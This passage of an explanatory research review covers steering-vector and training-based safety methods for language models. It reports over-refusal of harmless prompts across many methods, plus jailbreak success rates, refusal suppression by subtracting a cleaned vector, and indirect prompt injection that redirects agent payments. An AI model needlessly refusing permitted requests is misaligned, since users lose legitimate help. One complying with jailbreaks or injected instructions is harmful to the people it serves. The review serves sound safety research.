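| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard test set | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard test set | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Success of an attack spread over several messages | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
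| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The researchers found no refusals among the exam answers, so scores fell because the model got more questions wrong. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it often picked C. The MMLU loss grew from 10 points to 33 when the steering strength rose from 10 to 12. If the loss had grown with the square of the strength, it would have been only 44% larger, so this steering was well beyond the range where Wolf and colleagues' approximation is useful.

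O'Brien and colleagues then amplified a feature linked to Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of ability therefore seems to come from strong steering in general rather than from steering for safety.

Refusal steering had similar effects on Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%. The published table lists 60.65% as both the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts and its mathematics accuracy, so one of these is probably a copying error. Both experiments steered on every prompt. Not steering on harmless prompts, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, should avoid most of the damage if the detector is accurate.

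### Sharp directions

Wolf and colleagues' theory measures steering by its length, but two vectors of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the directions that do the most. They take a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as the "I" in "I can't", and define a loss $L(v)$, the average of $-\log p(\text{token})$ when the steering vector is $v$. The matrix of second derivatives of this loss,

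$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

describes its curvature. In a "sharp" direction, where the curvature is large, a small change to the vector can change the output a lot, and the change differs from prompt to prompt. In a "flat" direction, the output barely responds.

Suppose the curvature is 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second, and the steering vector is $(10, 2)$. The curvature term is $1 \times 10^2 + 100 \times 2^2 = 500$. The second component contributes 400 of this, although it makes up only about 4% of the vector's squared length. Removing it leaves $(10, 0)$, which points in almost the same direction but has a curvature term of only 100.

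"Sharp removal" does this for the 15 sharpest directions, $e_1$ to $e_{15}$:

$$v_{\text{cleaned}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (e_i^\top v)\,e_i$$

In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these directions accounted for 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Finding them requires gradients on 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer. However, the model's weights stay fixed, and the cleaned vector adds no computation afterwards.

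Azizi and colleagues used only 20 pairs of examples to build a vector intended to strengthen refusal. At high strength, it reduced refusals instead. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, but rose to between 88% and 98% with the cleaned vector. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 62% to between 24% and 52% with the original vector and rose to between 74% and 76% with the cleaned one.

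The cleaned vector also scored better in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, honesty and refusal. Most of these comparisons used only 50 replies, and the refusal scores were based largely on phrase matching. A language-model judge gave quite different figures for Mistral (52% refusals without steering, compared with 12% by phrase matching), but the cleaned vector still scored higher than the original, 88% to 68%.

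Azizi and colleagues say that the small sharp component accounts for nearly all of the disruption to Llama's output. Part of their evidence is that steering with this component alone disrupted the output about as much as steering with the whole vector. But they had first scaled the component up to the full vector's length, so this result doesn't show how much it disrupts the output at its natural size. Better evidence is that removing the component reduced the disruption by a factor of three to four.

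Sharp removal reduces the needless refusals that steering causes but doesn't eliminate them. On 100 harmless XSTest prompts, Qwen refused 4% without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the cleaned one. At twice that strength, it refused 53% of the prompts outright with the original vector and 6% with the cleaned one, which mostly produced partial answers. These tests used strengths of 1 to 3, but the large gains in refusal came at strength 5. Azizi and colleagues don't report XSTest results at strength 5, so those gains can't be compared with the needless refusals at the same strength.

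A cleaned vector is also more useful to an attacker. When the researchers subtracted the cleaned vector to suppress refusal, Qwen fully complied with 66% of harmful requests, compared with 56% when they subtracted the original.

### Steering for another purpose

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as changing their personality or reducing needless refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering vectors meant to reduce needless refusals lowered Llama-8B-Instruct's resistance to jailbreaks by 35% to 55%. Steering to reduce made-up answers did not reduce accuracy on standard tests, but accuracy fell substantially on unfamiliar kinds of input.

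An audit from March 2026, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, examined vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and hostility to LGBTQ rights. The researchers made each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations for one answer letter from those for the opposite answer. They gave six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both plainly and with two simple attacks. One attack forbids apologies and other refusal wording, and the other dictates how the reply must begin.

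Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without an attack, the changes were usually under 15 points, but some were larger. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%, and adding an attack raised it to 80%.

The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but so did self-awareness, while a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them more resistant. The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, the researchers measured how much attack success changed per unit of steering strength, and fitted a straight line:

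$$\text{change in attack success} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. Under the attack that dictates the opening, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. For Qwen2.5-32B, $\gamma_1$ was −193, so a vector with a cosine 0.1 higher would lower attack success by about 19 more points per unit of strength. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, which makes the fit less impressive.

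Qwen2.5-3B was the exception, with overlap explaining 2% of the variation. But steering changed this model's attack success by only 1.4 points on average under the same attack, so there was little variation to explain. The exception is therefore only weak evidence against the link in larger models.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction also affects how models respond to harmless requests. The vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights, which points partly towards refusal, made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests much more often, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse less often. A developer who saw only the drop in refusals might take it for an improvement.

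### Repairing the vector

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the problem, removing that direction from the steering vector should help. The audit tested this using the same projection that Arditi and colleagues applied to activations. For the five larger models, this shrank the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. Refusal may depend on several directions, so removing one leaves the others, and later layers may also rebuild the removed direction.

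Two of the audit's researchers followed it up in August 2026. Instead of assuming which direction does the damage, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for it. They adjust a direction $u$ by gradient descent, remove it from the steering vector in the same way, and look for the best solution to

$$\min_u\ L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

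The safety loss is high if steering makes refusal words less likely on harmful prompts. The second term limits how far the repaired vector's effect may differ from the original's, and the third penalises any extra refusals of harmless prompts. When the search breaks one of these limits, the software gives it more weight. This is training-free only in the looser sense that the language model's weights don't change. Li and Kasneci also call their method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering tested in PatchBench.

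They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in seven settings, six of them jailbreak attacks. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the worst rate for any combination of trait and setting.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
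| Refusal direction removed | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought every model's attack success rate close to or below its unsteered level. The search used three simple attack templates, but the repair also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. At a higher steering strength, for example, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B by 48 points, compared with 1.4 points for the repaired vectors.

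The vectors mostly kept their intended effects. The change in behaviour averaged 105% of the original for Qwen2.5-7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5-14B. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered rate.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that weakens safety is largely separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour. Their results support this for the three traits, which they chose because they were the easiest to steer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vectors usually pushed attack success below the unsteered rate, whether they were added or subtracted. Removing a harmful component would explain only a return to the unsteered rate, so the method does more than remove damage. The further drop may occur because the search rewards extra refusals of harmful prompts as well as restored ones.

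The limits on the search are essential. With the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised refusals of harmless prompts by 13 points over the unsteered model. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points and eliminated the intended effect, but lowered attack success by only about 2 points compared with the full method.

Each vector needs its own search, which requires gradients and a collection of harmful, harmless and trait-related prompts. Many developers who steer a chatbot to sound friendlier won't run this search, but they can at least test the chatbot on jailbreaks and harmless prompts with the vector switched on.

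## What stays unchanged, and how training compares

Every method so far changes how a model responds to a harmful request without removing what the model knows about the subject. Most only help with harm the model already recognises. Training can draw on the same internal knowledge and store the change in the weights, but results are mixed.

### Harmful knowledge

Prompts, decoding rules and steering don't change a model's weights, so switching them off restores the original model, including everything it learned about pathogens or explosives. Weight edits such as ROSI do change the weights, but they target refusal rather than factual knowledge. No published study seems to have measured a model's harmful knowledge before and after such an edit, but it is fairly safe to infer that the knowledge remains.

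Ordinary safety training doesn't remove the knowledge either. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its open-weight model gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. The model's refusal rate on those prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it could still perform as well on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

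A developer who doesn't want a model to have the knowledge has to act earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters text that could help with biological weapons out of the pre-training data. This limited the related abilities of 6.9-billion-parameter models about as well as existing safeguards added after pre-training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filters the data, and repeatedly adjusts the model during pre-training to make it worse at the unwanted subject, which was medicine in the tests. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

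Even a model that never learned a piece of harmful information can use it if it appears in the prompt, as *Deep Ignorance* also found. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models with web search can look it up. Refusal therefore still matters for filtered models.

### Requests the model misjudges

A method that strengthens a model's recognition of harm does little when a prompt doesn't trigger that recognition. Chua and colleagues also tested CAST, the conditional steering method, on Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered PAIR's success rate from 47% to 37%, but lowered CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 34.3%. CodeAttack's prompts look much like harmless ones in the model's activations. CAST also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 11% to 28%.

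Prompts are a partial exception because they can bring in a rule from outside. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models write their own safety guidelines from a few labelled examples. Qwen3-4B wrote that it should respond as usual if a prompt was clearly fictional, which leaves an opening for harmful requests disguised as stories. The larger Qwen3-8B wrote a rule against helping with unethical acts even in fiction. When the researchers gave this rule to the 4B model, its average score on harmful and harmless prompts rose from 78% to 93%, so it could evidently apply a distinction that it had failed to write down itself.

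In some cases, the model still can't tell whether the rule applies. It also still makes errors on harmless requests, and steering can add to them. In PatchBench, steering increased errors on harmless prompts that resembled the failures it had repaired.

### Who can remove the defence

Anyone who runs a model can switch these defences off, and anyone who has the weights can undo an edit or fine-tune the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. It describes the techniques for preventing this as immature.

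Training-free methods therefore protect against misuse by users, but not by operators. A company that runs a chatbot can prevent its customers from accessing the weights and software, and can also filter inputs and outputs.

The experiments don't show whether any company uses steering or weight edits in a commercial product. Researchers ran nearly all of them on open-weight models that they controlled.

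### Long conversations, other languages and agents

Most tests of these methods use a single request. Kwon and colleagues checked whether ALTSTEER's detector still works when a harmless question and answer on the same topic come first. It detected 89.5% of harmful requests, down from 93.0%. The drop is small, but the test covered only two turns. The MASCing results on harmful requests spread over several messages are more informative, though they concern changes to a model's choice of experts, not steering vectors.

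Steering for other purposes can fade or break down over time. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns on five general concepts. With an ordinary added vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%. The software stores the steered activations from earlier turns, so the effect of steering may build up over the conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also tracks repetition when steering for honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10. There seems to be no comparable 20-turn test for refusal.

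Refusal directions carry over well to other languages if they come from a language in which the model is well aligned. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to restore refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.35 points. The transfer failed when the unsteered rate (presumably of harmful requests answered) was below 15%, where there was little room to improve, and backfired when it was above 60%.

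The reverse transfer is less reliable. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from strongly misaligned languages failed to control refusal in any language. ROSI had the same problem with uncensored models. So developers should take the direction from English or another well-aligned language and test it in each language they serve.

The evidence on agents, models that act through software tools, is less encouraging. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) presents the same requests to five models with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts and a list of 20 forbidden actions. With tools, each model behaved unsafely on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Steering it back to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe actions, mostly by making the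 model use its tools less. Stronger steering nearly eliminated unsafe actions but suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

### Attackers who adapt

The best adaptive tests of steering concern a different problem with agents. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text obeys it. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, computed a direction $\hat d$ from the difference between cases where a model followed such instructions and cases where it resisted them. The software subtracts this direction from every token that a tool returns, while the model is reading:

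$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat d\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much activations normally vary along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The fraction restores the activation's original length. If $h = (3,4)$, $\hat d = (0,1)$ and $\alpha\sigma = 4$, subtraction gives $(3,0)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives $(5,0)$.

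On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, CounterSteer cut the success rate of fixed attacks on five models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models still completed at least 93% as many harmless tasks as before.

Russinovich then tried attackers who knew about the defence. One program repeatedly rewrote its hidden instructions in response to what the agent did. It succeeded 67% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer. Results for Qwen3-30B were similar. Most of the remaining successes came from the starting attacks, and six rounds of rewriting added only about 3 percentage points. Another attacker had the exact vector and used gradients to optimise a suffix against it, but succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases.

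A simpler attack, which tried 24 wordings of each hidden instruction, exposed the main weakness. A case counted as broken if any wording worked. The attack broke 3 of 18 cases when the aim was to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice. When the aim was to change a detail in a legitimate action, such as the account that receives a payment, it broke 13 of 18, compared with all 18 without a defence.

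With CounterSteer, 30% of individual attempts to change a detail succeeded, compared with 71% without it. The defence therefore helps a lot against someone who gets one try, but much less against someone who gets 24.

The wordings that worked best were bland corrections, whereas the steering direction came from instructions with a more authoritative tone. Timing also seems to matter, since probes couldn't detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail until the model was writing it, and steering at that point didn't help either. With SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, the same attack succeeded in 1 of 18 cases, though SecAlign's training data included the same families of wording.

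A refusal vector fitted to plain harmful requests could have the same trouble with unfamiliar wording, although refusal may behave differently from prompt injection. Prompt-based defences are not a safe alternative. In October 2025, researchers reported that several had failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Training on what the model already knows

Training can make a model act on its existing judgements without a prompt or extra software. It isn't always more effective than methods without training. For example, Any-Depth Alignment's probe stopped many more long harmful answers than deep alignment training did. But some training methods have reduced both kinds of error.

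HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals become active together. For a harmful prompt, part of the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between an activation and one of the two directions, and $m$ is the target. Suppose that $m = 0.5$ and a role-play jailbreak gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ but $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The loss of 0.4 comes entirely from the weak refusal signal, so training strengthens it. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either signal. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises harm only once it starts writing.

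HARC also trains on ordinary examples of refusal, but those examples alone don't explain its gains. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the same data without the extra loss left an average attack success rate of 16% and raised over-refusal on XSTest to 24%, compared with 9% and 3.5% for HARC. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC, and Chua and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who knew about it.

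Safety Instincts needs no labels. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, noticed that models are more certain of their words when they refuse than when they give harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe replies to jailbreaks and 1.16 for harmful ones. They therefore used reinforcement learning to reward low entropy. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and training favours the ones with below-average entropy:

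$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}, \qquad r_i = -\bar H_i$$

If four replies have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, their scores are about 1.1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.1. If the two confident replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

Shen and colleagues call this a safety instinct, but refusals are also highly repetitive, and any stock phrase has low entropy. The reward doesn't distinguish justified refusals from needless ones. The 15,000 prompts had no labels, but they came from a collection made for safety training, so the choice of prompts supplied some of the information that labels would have. Shen and colleagues found that the model began to refuse some harmless questions if training went on too long, and they suggest stopping early.

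*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels only to mark each prompt as harmful or harmless. It prompts the model to reason about safety before answering, then uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals of harmful prompts and penalise refusals of harmless ones, without grading the reasoning. A separate reward model scores the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts, so the method needs supervision beyond these labels. Training needed fewer than 200 steps.

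The table gives average attack success rates on each study's own set of attacks, so the rates can't be compared across methods. HARC's over-refusal rates come from XSTest and AlphaAlign's from CoCoNot.

| Method and model | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 9% | 10.9% → 3.5% |
| HARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 13% | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Safety Instincts, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% → 0.9% | not given |
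| Safety Instincts, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% → 0.1% | not given |
| AlphaAlign, Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7% → 1.3% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| AlphaAlign, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.3% → 0.2% | 3.7% → 6.9% |

The near-zero figures for Safety Instincts come from jailbreaks written in advance. A random search that adapted its prompts to the model still succeeded against the trained Qwen models 11% to 29% of the time, but never against the Llama models. AlphaAlign resisted PAIR and GCG well, but it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on school mathematics by 8.3 points. Its main comparison also doesn't test the untrained model with the same instruction to reason about safety. SAGE achieved large gains from such an instruction alone, so some of AlphaAlign's improvement may come from its prompt.

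### One guideline, prompted or trained in

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between prompting and training. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a guideline from a small set of harmful and harmless examples.
2. It applies the guideline to new prompts and rewrites it in light of its own mistakes, four times over.
3. It keeps the version that scores best by its own judgement.
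4. The developer either puts the guideline in the prompt or fine-tunes the model on answers written with the guideline, so that it no longer needs to see it.

The training used 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts closely resemble jailbreaks. The first number is the share of harmful prompts handled safely, and the second is the share of harmless prompts not refused.

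| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 48.6%, 96.7% | 52.4%, 96.2% |
| Short safety reminder in the prompt | 85.7%, 96.2% | 87.1%, 93.3% |
| Own guideline in the prompt | 95.7%, 96.2% | 92.4%, 96.2% |
| Own guideline trained in | 90.0%, 83.3% | 94.3%, 80.9% |

Training made both models refuse many more of the harmless prompts, while putting the same guideline in the prompt caused almost no increase in these refusals. Even a short reminder gave a better average than training did. In one case, the trained 8B model generated reasoning in favor of writing a harmless fantasy scene and then refused anyway. A further round of training on preferred answers raised the share of harmless prompts answered by only 1 percentage point.

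Training did better than the reminder on a second set, where harmful requests are presented as educational material. The trained 8B model handled 78% of these safely, compared with 62% for the reminder, although its training examples came only from WildJailbreak. The trained model also refused few XSTest prompts, so the needless refusals mostly affect requests that closely resemble jailbreaks.

Neither trained model was close to secure. Wang and colleagues ran two automated attacks that adapted to each model, with only about 12 attempts per harmful request. The attacks succeeded 54% to 84% of the time on the original models, and still 28% to 58% of the time on the better of the two trained versions in each test. The researchers didn't run these attacks on models with the guideline in the prompt, so the guideline's advantage might not hold against them.

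### When training makes things worse

The June 2026 study by Ri and colleagues also tested six trained defences on reasoning models. R1-ACT trains a model on reasoning that includes an explicit check for harm, to activate knowledge it already has. ThinkSafe steers a model towards refusal, then trains it on the reasoning it writes. STAR-1 and SafeKey train on curated safety reasoning from outside the model, while RAPO and STAIR train on preferences between outputs. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

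| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9%, 6.0% | 47.3%, 38.5% | 26.5%, 44.9% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0%, 37.8% | 53.5%, 39.2% | 54.6%, 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9%, 44.6% | 40.8%, 40.8% | 18.8%, 52.3% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0%, 45.5% | 35.8%, 45.3% | 71.7%, 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3%, 28.0% | 52.7%, 33.5% | 71.0%, 19.4% |
| RAPO | 34.7%, 35.0% | 55.4%, 53.4% | 44.0%, 67.5% |
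| STAIR | 53.8%, 45.3% | 47.5%, 38.8% | 26.4%, 68.6% |

Training with RAPO made Qwen better at choosing what to refuse. It widened the gap between the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from 7 percentage points to 30, while SafePath's single sentence widened it to 18. After RAPO training, Qwen still refused a third of the harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic about Qwen when they conclude that both trained defences and prompts inserted into the reasoning mostly reduce harmful answers at the expense of refusing more harmless prompts.

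On GPT-OSS, by contrast, RAPO made the model answer more harmful prompts and refuse more harmless ones, so that it ended up refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. GPT-OSS had already been through extensive safety training, and further training may have overwritten some of it. R1-ACT made both errors more common on GPT-OSS and Phi, even though it was meant to draw on what the models already knew.

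Nguyen and colleagues compared more basic kinds of training in September 2026. They started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways: on good replies, on good replies with reasoning about safety, and on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on pairs gave the strongest protection against jailbreaks. It cut Gemma's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 59% to 3%, but raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 0.4% to 32%. After training on replies with safety reasoning, Gemma refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but 39% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

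They then looked for three properties that would make refusal robust and easy to adjust. Refusal shouldn't depend on a few fragile components, strengthening it shouldn't reduce general ability, and developers should be able to correct it with small edits. No training method provided all three. In Llama, steering towards refusal quickly destroyed general ability whichever training method they had used, and accuracy on a set of MMLU questions fell to between 0% and 4%. Gemma's accuracy barely changed under steering, but adjusting a single attention head didn't fix its behaviour, apparently because other heads compensated.

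Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, which suggests the three properties conflict. Their results show only that three methods failed to combine them on three models of similar size. Training on pairs also used about 11,000 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000. The study left out methods that learn from replies the model generates during training, so the result doesn't cover AlphaAlign or Safety Instincts.
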